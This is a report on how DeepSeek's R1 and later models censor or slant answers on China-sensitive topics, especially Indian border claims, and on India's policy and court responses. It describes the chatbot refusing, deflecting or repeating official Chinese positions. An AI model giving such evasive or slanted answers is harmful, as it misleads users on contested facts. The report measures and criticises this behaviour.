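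The researchers had selected those 10,030 questions because they were censored, so the set could not be used to measure how often R1 censors. They therefore generated 30 new questions on each of the 96 subjects, 2,880 in all. R1 censored every question on 66 subjects and more than 90% of the questions on 86. It censored two-thirds of the questions on the Great Leap Forward, Mao's disastrous industrial campaign, which was one of the least censored subjects.

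If R1 answers questions about Arunachal Pradesh the way it answers questions about Taiwan, removing the filter would replace "Let's talk about something else" with a statement that the land is China's. That would be worse for Padavi than the refusal he complained about.

R1's censorship could be weaker in some languages. When the researchers translated the 10,030 questions, R1 censored 99.6% in Chinese, 81.3% in Korean and 61.2% in Farsi. They did not test Hindi or any other Indian language. They also found no sign of censorship when R1 summarised or translated sensitive articles, so an Indian business using it for such work might never encounter the censorship.

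Arbabi and Kerschbaum (2026), in *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models*, got what looks like the opposite result. They put 100 questions on China-sensitive topics to eight AI services, including R1 from DeepSeek and a copy of R1 hosted by Amazon. They did not judge which answers were true. Instead they measured how far each service's answers were from everyone else's, in two ways:

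- **Distance in meaning.** Software turned each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and the researchers averaged its distance from the other seven answers. R1 from DeepSeek scored 0.0561. Amazon's copy scored 0.0286, almost the same as Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 0.0285.
- **Grading by other models.** Two AI models graded each answer for evasion, refusal and slant. On a ten-point scale, R1 from DeepSeek was typically six or seven points worse than the other services, and Amazon's copy was no worse than they were.

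Neither version of R1 stood out on 100 questions about sensitive American topics, so an unusual writing style alone doesn't explain DeepSeek's result. Going by this evidence alone, moving the model to another company's servers would fix nearly all of the problem.

The choice of questions could explain some of the conflict. *R1dacted* drew its topics from material that Chinese censors had deleted, while the audit used GPT-4o to write questions in ten categories. But the audit's questions were sensitive enough to produce a large effect on DeepSeek's own service.

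The measures also differ. *R1dacted* counts censored answers, whereas the audit reports median grades. If a third of the Amazon copy's answers had been slogans, its median grade could still have looked normal, but a censorship rate above 90% would have affected the median.

The remaining possibility is that the copies differed. Hosts choose their own settings, and DeepSeek has released more than one version of R1. Since censored answers nearly always lacked the reasoning stage, settings that affect how R1 reasons might also affect its answers to political questions. Neither study ran the same questions on several hosted copies to test this, so it remains a guess. The audit examined each service only from the outside, so it cannot show how much of the gap came from DeepSeek's filter.

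*Measuring Algorithmic Partisanship via Zero-Shot Classification and Its Implications on Political Discourse* (Chen, 2025) fits better with *R1dacted*, which describes a model that seldom refuses and often slants its answers. R1 responded to 99.3% of Chen's 300 political prompts, which covered countries including India and China, but it had the highest bias score of the six models. The score combines political leaning, tone, relevance and objectivity, so it does not measure loyalty to Beijing.

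The model's parameters probably contain strong pro-Beijing responses, which appear much more often in some set-ups than in others. An Indian host might get the same result as Amazon, but would have to test its own copy to know.

The popular statistic that R1 refused or deflected about 85% of prompts on sensitive Chinese topics doesn't help answer this question. IANS's *Chinese AI models lack credible data due to censorship* (2026) repeats the figure, which seems to come from a 1,156-question test by Promptfoo, an American security company, reported by The Washington Times (2025). *R1dacted* examined a public set of 1,156 questions, apparently the same one, and found that an OpenAI model censored about 83% of it. Many of the questions were harmful in any country, so refusing them is little evidence of Chinese censorship.

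### Smaller copies

Some early reports, including *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (February 2025), said that the censorship disappeared when people ran DeepSeek themselves. But the full R1 is too big for a laptop, so many people trying it at home were using distilled models. Fortune tested one with eight billion parameters on a MacBook. The model answered questions about Tiananmen and the Uyghurs but would not say whether Xi Jinping had done anything bad, a question it readily answered about Donald Trump.

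*R1dacted* supports the idea that distillation removes most of the censorship. It tested six distilled models on the 10,030 questions and found that none censored more than 0.3%. The largest, with 70 billion parameters, censored 0.15%. However, *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025) found that the 70-billion-parameter model refused questions on Chinese politics and sometimes gave answers in line with official positions. The smaller model behind myShakti also produced party slogans, so an operator that chooses a small model to save money cannot assume it will be neutral.

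### Newer DeepSeek models

No one appears to have published a test of DeepSeek's later models on questions about the Indian border. The closest evidence concerns China's other disputes and suggests that the later models are still slanted.

*Mapping Geopolitical Bias in 11 Large Language Models* (2025), since updated to cover 2026 models, scores answers from −2 (strongly pro-China) to +2 (strongly pro-American). On China's claims in the South China Sea, DeepSeek's V4 Flash averaged −1.82 and never refused. Its answers were nearly as pro-China in English (−1.73) as in Chinese (−1.91). Qwen 3.6 Plus, another Chinese model, averaged −1.19, and OpenAI's GPT-5.3 averaged +0.54.

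Ko (2026), in *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models*, used a third-party service to ask 17 models ten questions about Taiwan in both Chinese and English. DeepSeek Chat passed five in Chinese and only one in English, the language of the Indian newsroom tests. Ko, a member of Taiwan's parliament, set a strict standard. An answer had to acknowledge Taiwan's sovereignty to pass, so a neutral description of the dispute could fail.

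The US government has looked at the subject only in passing. NIST, the American standards agency, evaluated R1, an updated R1 and V3.1, and listed censorship among its concerns. The three models repeated inaccurate Communist Party narratives four times as often as the American models, according to Digital Watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek*. CAISI (2026), an evaluation of V4 Pro by NIST's AI centre, covers only the model's capability and cost.

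Ko also cites research from Johns Hopkins University in which answers about border disputes favoured India in Hindi and China in Chinese. Testing an Indian-hosted model properly would therefore mean asking about Arunachal Pradesh more than once in English and in each of several Indian languages, which any company hosting the model could do in an afternoon.

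## What the government, Parliament and the courts did

By late 2026 the Indian government had not announced a block on DeepSeek or a state-run copy of its model. It had put money into Indian models, but under a programme it began before R1 came out. Officials and judges who dealt with DeepSeek discussed what it might do with Indian data, and nobody in government seems to have acted on its answers about the border.

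### The finance ministry's note

On 29 January 2025, while newsrooms were still testing the app, the finance ministry's Department of Expenditure issued a note advising against the use of AI tools on office devices. This was the first official restriction, and the department gave "risks for confidentiality" as the reason (Rediff, 2025).

*India's finance ministry asks employees to avoid AI tools like ChatGPT, DeepSeek*, by Singh and Ohri, reports that the ministry's note appeared on social media on 4 February. The ministry is very unlikely to have been objecting to answers about the border, because the note also covered ChatGPT, which had told Republic World that Arunachal Pradesh is in India.

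### The petition in the Delhi High Court

According to *Deepseek AI Under Scrutiny*, a note on the case by the law firm King Stubb & Kasiva, the lawyer Bhavna Sharma asked the Delhi High Court to have DeepSeek blocked on every platform, not just office computers, under Section 69A of the Information Technology Act. India had used the same power to block TikTok.

Section 69A allows blocking in the interest of India's sovereignty and integrity, among other grounds. DeepSeek's refusal to call Arunachal Pradesh an Indian state fits that ground better than an insecure database does. Sharma called DeepSeek detrimental to sovereignty and integrity, according to Bar and Bench, a legal news site, but that is the statute's wording, and a lawyer seeking a block would use it whatever the complaint. The press accounts of the petition describe leaked chat histories, cyber attacks and the security of government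 systems, and do not mention Arunachal Pradesh.

On 12 February the court told the government's lawyer to find out the ministry's position. It listed the case again for 20 February but ran out of time and put it off until 16 April, according to Asianet Newsable's *Will India ban China's DeepSeek?* (2025). Sharma's lawyer asked for an earlier date, and on 25 February the judges refused. "Don't use it if it's so harmful," they said, as quoted in DT Next's *Delhi HC says no to early hearing on plea over DeepSeek ban*. They added that similar platforms had been available in India for a long time.

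This is a fair answer to people worried about their own chats, but a poor one to people whose details someone else types into the app or whose records are held in an office where an official uses it. Sharma's petition covered government data as well. The answer also would not have satisfied Gowaal Padavi, who objected to the content the app was showing other Indians.

By the autumn the court sounded more worried. On 29 October (Storyboard18, *Delhi High Court seeks Centre's plan to address concerns over AI chatbot*, 2025), Chief Justice Devendra Kumar Upadhyaya and Justice Tushar Rao Gedela said there was "no doubt" that the issue needed tackling early. "How is the ministry going to tackle this?" they asked the government's lawyer. The lawyer still needed time to get the ministry's position, which the court had first sought more than eight months earlier. The judges allowed this and said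 they would hear the case with others on similar issues.

No later hearing seems to have been reported, so the case may well still be pending. There is no public sign of a block either, and India would find it hard to ban such a famous app quietly. Its June 2020 ban on TikTok was widely known and still causing arguments in November 2026, when the same court criticised TikTok for concealing the ban in a copyright case (Jha, in *Delhi High Court slams TikTok for concealing its ban in India*).

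The comparison with TikTok also suggests why Padavi's demand had no effect. A chatbot changing the subject is a much smaller provocation than the deadly clash that led to the 2020 bans, and in 2025 the government was trying to repair relations with Beijing.

### The reply to Manish Tewari

Ashwini Vaishnaw had promised in January to host DeepSeek "very soon". The best evidence of what became of the promise is a written parliamentary reply of 23 July 2025 to Manish Tewari, a Congress MP. Tewari asked four things:

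- whether the government knew of the privacy and security concerns about the DeepSeek app
- what it had done to assess how the app stored and processed Indians' data
- why it had not banned the app when other countries had restricted it
- whether it planned an advisory or new regulation to prevent misuse of that data.

Arunachal Pradesh was not among them. Even an opposition MP who asked why the app was still available raised only data and security concerns.

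Jitin Prasada, the junior IT minister, gave one combined answer to all four and never named DeepSeek in it. The published text, the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology's *डीपसीक एआई के साथ डेटा निजता और राष्ट्रीय सुरक्षा संबंधी चिंताएँ* ("Data privacy and national security concerns with DeepSeek AI", 2025), opens with the size of India's IT industry and its place in world AI rankings, then gives a long list of laws. Many punish individuals for crimes such as identity theft, impersonation, publishing obscene images and defamation. Someone could use DeepSeek to commit those crimes, but the provisions have little bearing on a company that stores its users' chats in China.

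Prasada also listed guidance from CERT-In, the cyber-security agency, including a March 2025 advisory on using generative AI responsibly and July 2025 technical guidelines on "bills of materials". These are inventories of the components in a piece of software or an AI system. A good one could help anyone buying a chatbot built on DeepSeek, because it would show which model the chatbot used. But none of this guidance explained why the government had taken no action against the app.

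According to the passage on hosting, MeitY was putting open-weight models on AIRAWAT, a state computing system that C-DAC, the government's computing research centre, runs in Pune. Three models, all from Meta's Llama family, were already live. Developers could pay to connect their own software to them.

Telangana Today reported that in January Vaishnaw had cited Llama as a model India had already hosted, so MeitY was still listing only the same family of models six months later. If the ministry had hosted a copy of DeepSeek, it would surely have said so when answering a question about DeepSeek. No later official statement appears to add DeepSeek to the list.

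MeitY did not explain the delay. Krutrim had been offering the full R1 from Indian servers since February, which may have made a government copy less urgent. The model is also big and costly to run, and the security tests that officials promised in January may have held it up. These are guesses, and the simplest explanation may be that the minister made the promise in a week when DeepSeek was getting wide attention, and the ministry then had other priorities.

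AIRAWAT sells access to developers, so a copy of R1 hosted there would have reached users of DeepSeek's app only if a company had built a rival app on it.

### Rules for AI and personal data

MeitY released its AI governance guidelines on 5 November 2025. Their seven principles include "Innovation over Restraint", and the guidelines are meant to prevent harms such as deepfakes, bias, misinformation and discrimination. A chatbot answer that assigns Indian territory to China could plausibly count as bias or misinformation. But the guidelines, which are for developers and regulators, create no new power to make DeepSeek change an answer.

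On 3 December, Vaishnaw told the Lok Sabha that the Digital Personal Data Protection Act covers all AI apps and models, according to The Tribune's *AI apps, AI models covered under latest personal data protection law*. The act requires companies to get informed consent, collect data only for a stated purpose, and erase it when they no longer need it. Fines go up to ₹250 crore.

Vaishnaw also acknowledged that before this act there had been no mechanism for protecting personal data. Less than five months earlier, his ministry had answered a question about DeepSeek's handling of personal data by listing existing laws. The list included the data protection act, which was not yet in force.

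His assurance that citizens' data was now protected was also premature. The rules that MeitY notified in November 2025 gave companies 18 months to meet most of their duties. The act also lets personal data leave India unless the government restricts transfers to a particular country, so storing Indian users' chats in China is not in itself a breach. The government could stop the flow without blocking the app by restricting transfers to China, but that would affect many companies besides DeepSeek.

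Parliament's fullest look at AI came in March 2026, in the Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology's *Impact of Emergence of Artificial Intelligence and Related Issues* (2026). The committee questioned MeitY officials on 9 January and 5 March 2025, so its first two hearings fell on either side of the DeepSeek row. The report's chapter on the IndiaAI Mission and the eleven recommendations in its section on MeitY do not mention DeepSeek or discuss foreign chatbots' answers to Indians about India's borders. Two summaries of the report, PRS Legislative Research's *Standing Committee Report Summary* and Reddy's *#155 A sneak peak into the Indian Government's thinking on AI*, do not mention DeepSeek either.

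The committee came closest to this problem when it asked about media reports that people in a country with low digital literacy might accept misleading AI output as truth, which reasonably describes the danger of a chatbot's account of Ladakh. MeitY replied by citing digital literacy schemes, tools for checking facts and detecting deepfakes, and rules on labelling AI-generated content. Labels help viewers who might mistake a fake video for a real one, but they don't help someone who knows they are talking to a chatbot and believes it anyway.

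The committee also asked about algorithmic bias, and MeitY pointed to its "Safe & Trusted AI" projects. The one listed under bias mitigation is about healthcare. Safe & Trusted AI has a five-year budget of ₹20.46 crore, about 0.2% of the IndiaAI Mission's total.

### Results of the Indian model programme

The proposal to build Indian models got much further than the other two. IndiaAI first chose Sarvam AI, Soket AI, Gnani AI and Gan AI, and then eight more developers, including Tech Mahindra and BharatGen, a consortium led by IIT Bombay. By July 2026 the government was backing 20 proposals, 12 for large language models and eight for small ones, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models Under IndiaAI Mission*.

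The government helps pay for the chosen startups' computing, partly through grants and partly in return for equity. It also expanded the pool of subsidised GPUs from the 18,693 that Vaishnaw announced in January 2025 to 38,231. These cost under ₹65 an hour, compared with a global price that MeitY put at more than ₹200.

On 5 February 2025 Vaishnaw promised India's first foundation model in about ten months. A government headline, Digital India's *India Accelerates AI Self-Reliance*, gave the end of 2025 as the launch date for a national model. Whether India met the deadline depends on which model counts. In November 2025 the science ministry hailed BharatGen's model as India's first sovereign multilingual one, in a press release cited by the Institute of South Asian Studies (2026), a research institute in Singapore. IMPRI's *From Proposals to Products* reports that developers in the programme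 had publicly launched three models by February 2026 and describes that as strong progress, although three is 15% of the 20 proposals.

Sarvam's two models are the most relevant to the argument over DeepSeek, because anyone can download them. The company introduced them at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi and released the parameters in March 2026. The larger model has 105 billion parameters, less than a sixth of R1's size but just over the Mission's goal of 100 billion. An Indian business that wants to run a model on its own servers can therefore now choose an Indian one instead of a Chinese or American one.

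Sarvam's models are progress in reducing India's dependence on foreign AI, within the limits that were obvious in January 2025. Sarvam trained them on GPUs from the IndiaAI Mission, with data-centre support from Yotta and technical support from Nvidia, according to CIOL's *Sarvam launches open weight AI models built for multilingual India*. The Mission's stated goals for its models cover size, Indian languages and sectors such as healthcare and farming. They do not include a test of how a model describes India's borders, though a wrong answer from a state-backed model would embarrass the government far more than one from DeepSeek.

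The government cut the Mission's allocation for 2026–27 by 50%, while MeitY's overall budget fell by 17%, according to *IT committee flags funding cuts and delays*. The parliamentary committee criticised the cuts, but it also complained that the ministry had not used all its earlier allocations, so the Mission's cut may partly reflect slow spending. Either way, a government alarmed by DeepSeek in January 2025 would be unlikely to halve this budget a year later.

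### Whether the row changed policy

The dates in the committee's report suggest that the minister's call for proposals to build an Indian chatbot was not a response to DeepSeek. The call came within days of the Chinese chatbot's refusal to recognise Arunachal Pradesh as an Indian state, and *India Pushes to Build Indigenous AI* points out that it came just ten days after DeepSeek released R1. This timing makes the call look like a response to DeepSeek, if not to its answers about the border.

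| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 March 2024 | The cabinet approves the IndiaAI Mission, with ₹1,971 crore for a centre to develop Indian models |
| 16 August 2024 | IndiaAI invites companies to supply GPUs |
| 2 December 2024 | IndiaAI opens the bids |
| Probably 9 January 2025 | MeitY tells the committee that it intends to call for proposals for Indian models |
| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek releases R1 |
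| Week of 27 January 2025 | The refusal over Arunachal Pradesh spreads on X |
| 30 January 2025 | Vaishnaw announces the GPUs and the call for proposals |

MeitY's secretary, its top civil servant, told the committee that the ministry had been discussing the call when it last appeared, and had since issued it and received 67 applications. IndiaAI had 67 applications in mid-February, so the secretary was almost certainly speaking at the 5 March hearing. The previous hearing on the subject was on 9 January, eleven days before R1 was released. If the secretary meant that hearing, neither the row nor DeepSeek itself can have prompted the call.

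DeepSeek may still have affected the timing and reception of India's AI programme. Vaishnaw used the company's low costs to defend India's own budget, and several Indian AI leaders said that DeepSeek had inspired them. Some of the 506 proposals probably came from people who would not have thought such work possible a month earlier. The Institute of South Asian Studies adds an economic reason for the programme, which is that models like DeepSeek could displace the low-cost services on which India's IT industry depends. None of this depended on what DeepSeek said about Arunachal Pradesh.

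The closest thing to an official acknowledgement of the border problem is a line in a white paper from the Office of the Principal Scientific Adviser, which advises the government on science. The paper argues that dependence on foreign models limits India's ability to ensure "alignment with national priorities". That phrase could refer to answers about Tawang, or to something unrelated to the border, such as crop advice in Marathi.

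The government did not cite DeepSeek's answers about the border in any of the decisions described here. Officials do not always give their real reasons, and with relations improving they had some cause to avoid a public quarrel with China over a chatbot. Private concern about Arunachal Pradesh could have strengthened the case for Indian models without appearing in any document. But there is no sign that the government used Section 69A in this case, although the power suited this complaint and the government had used it against hundreds of other Chinese apps.
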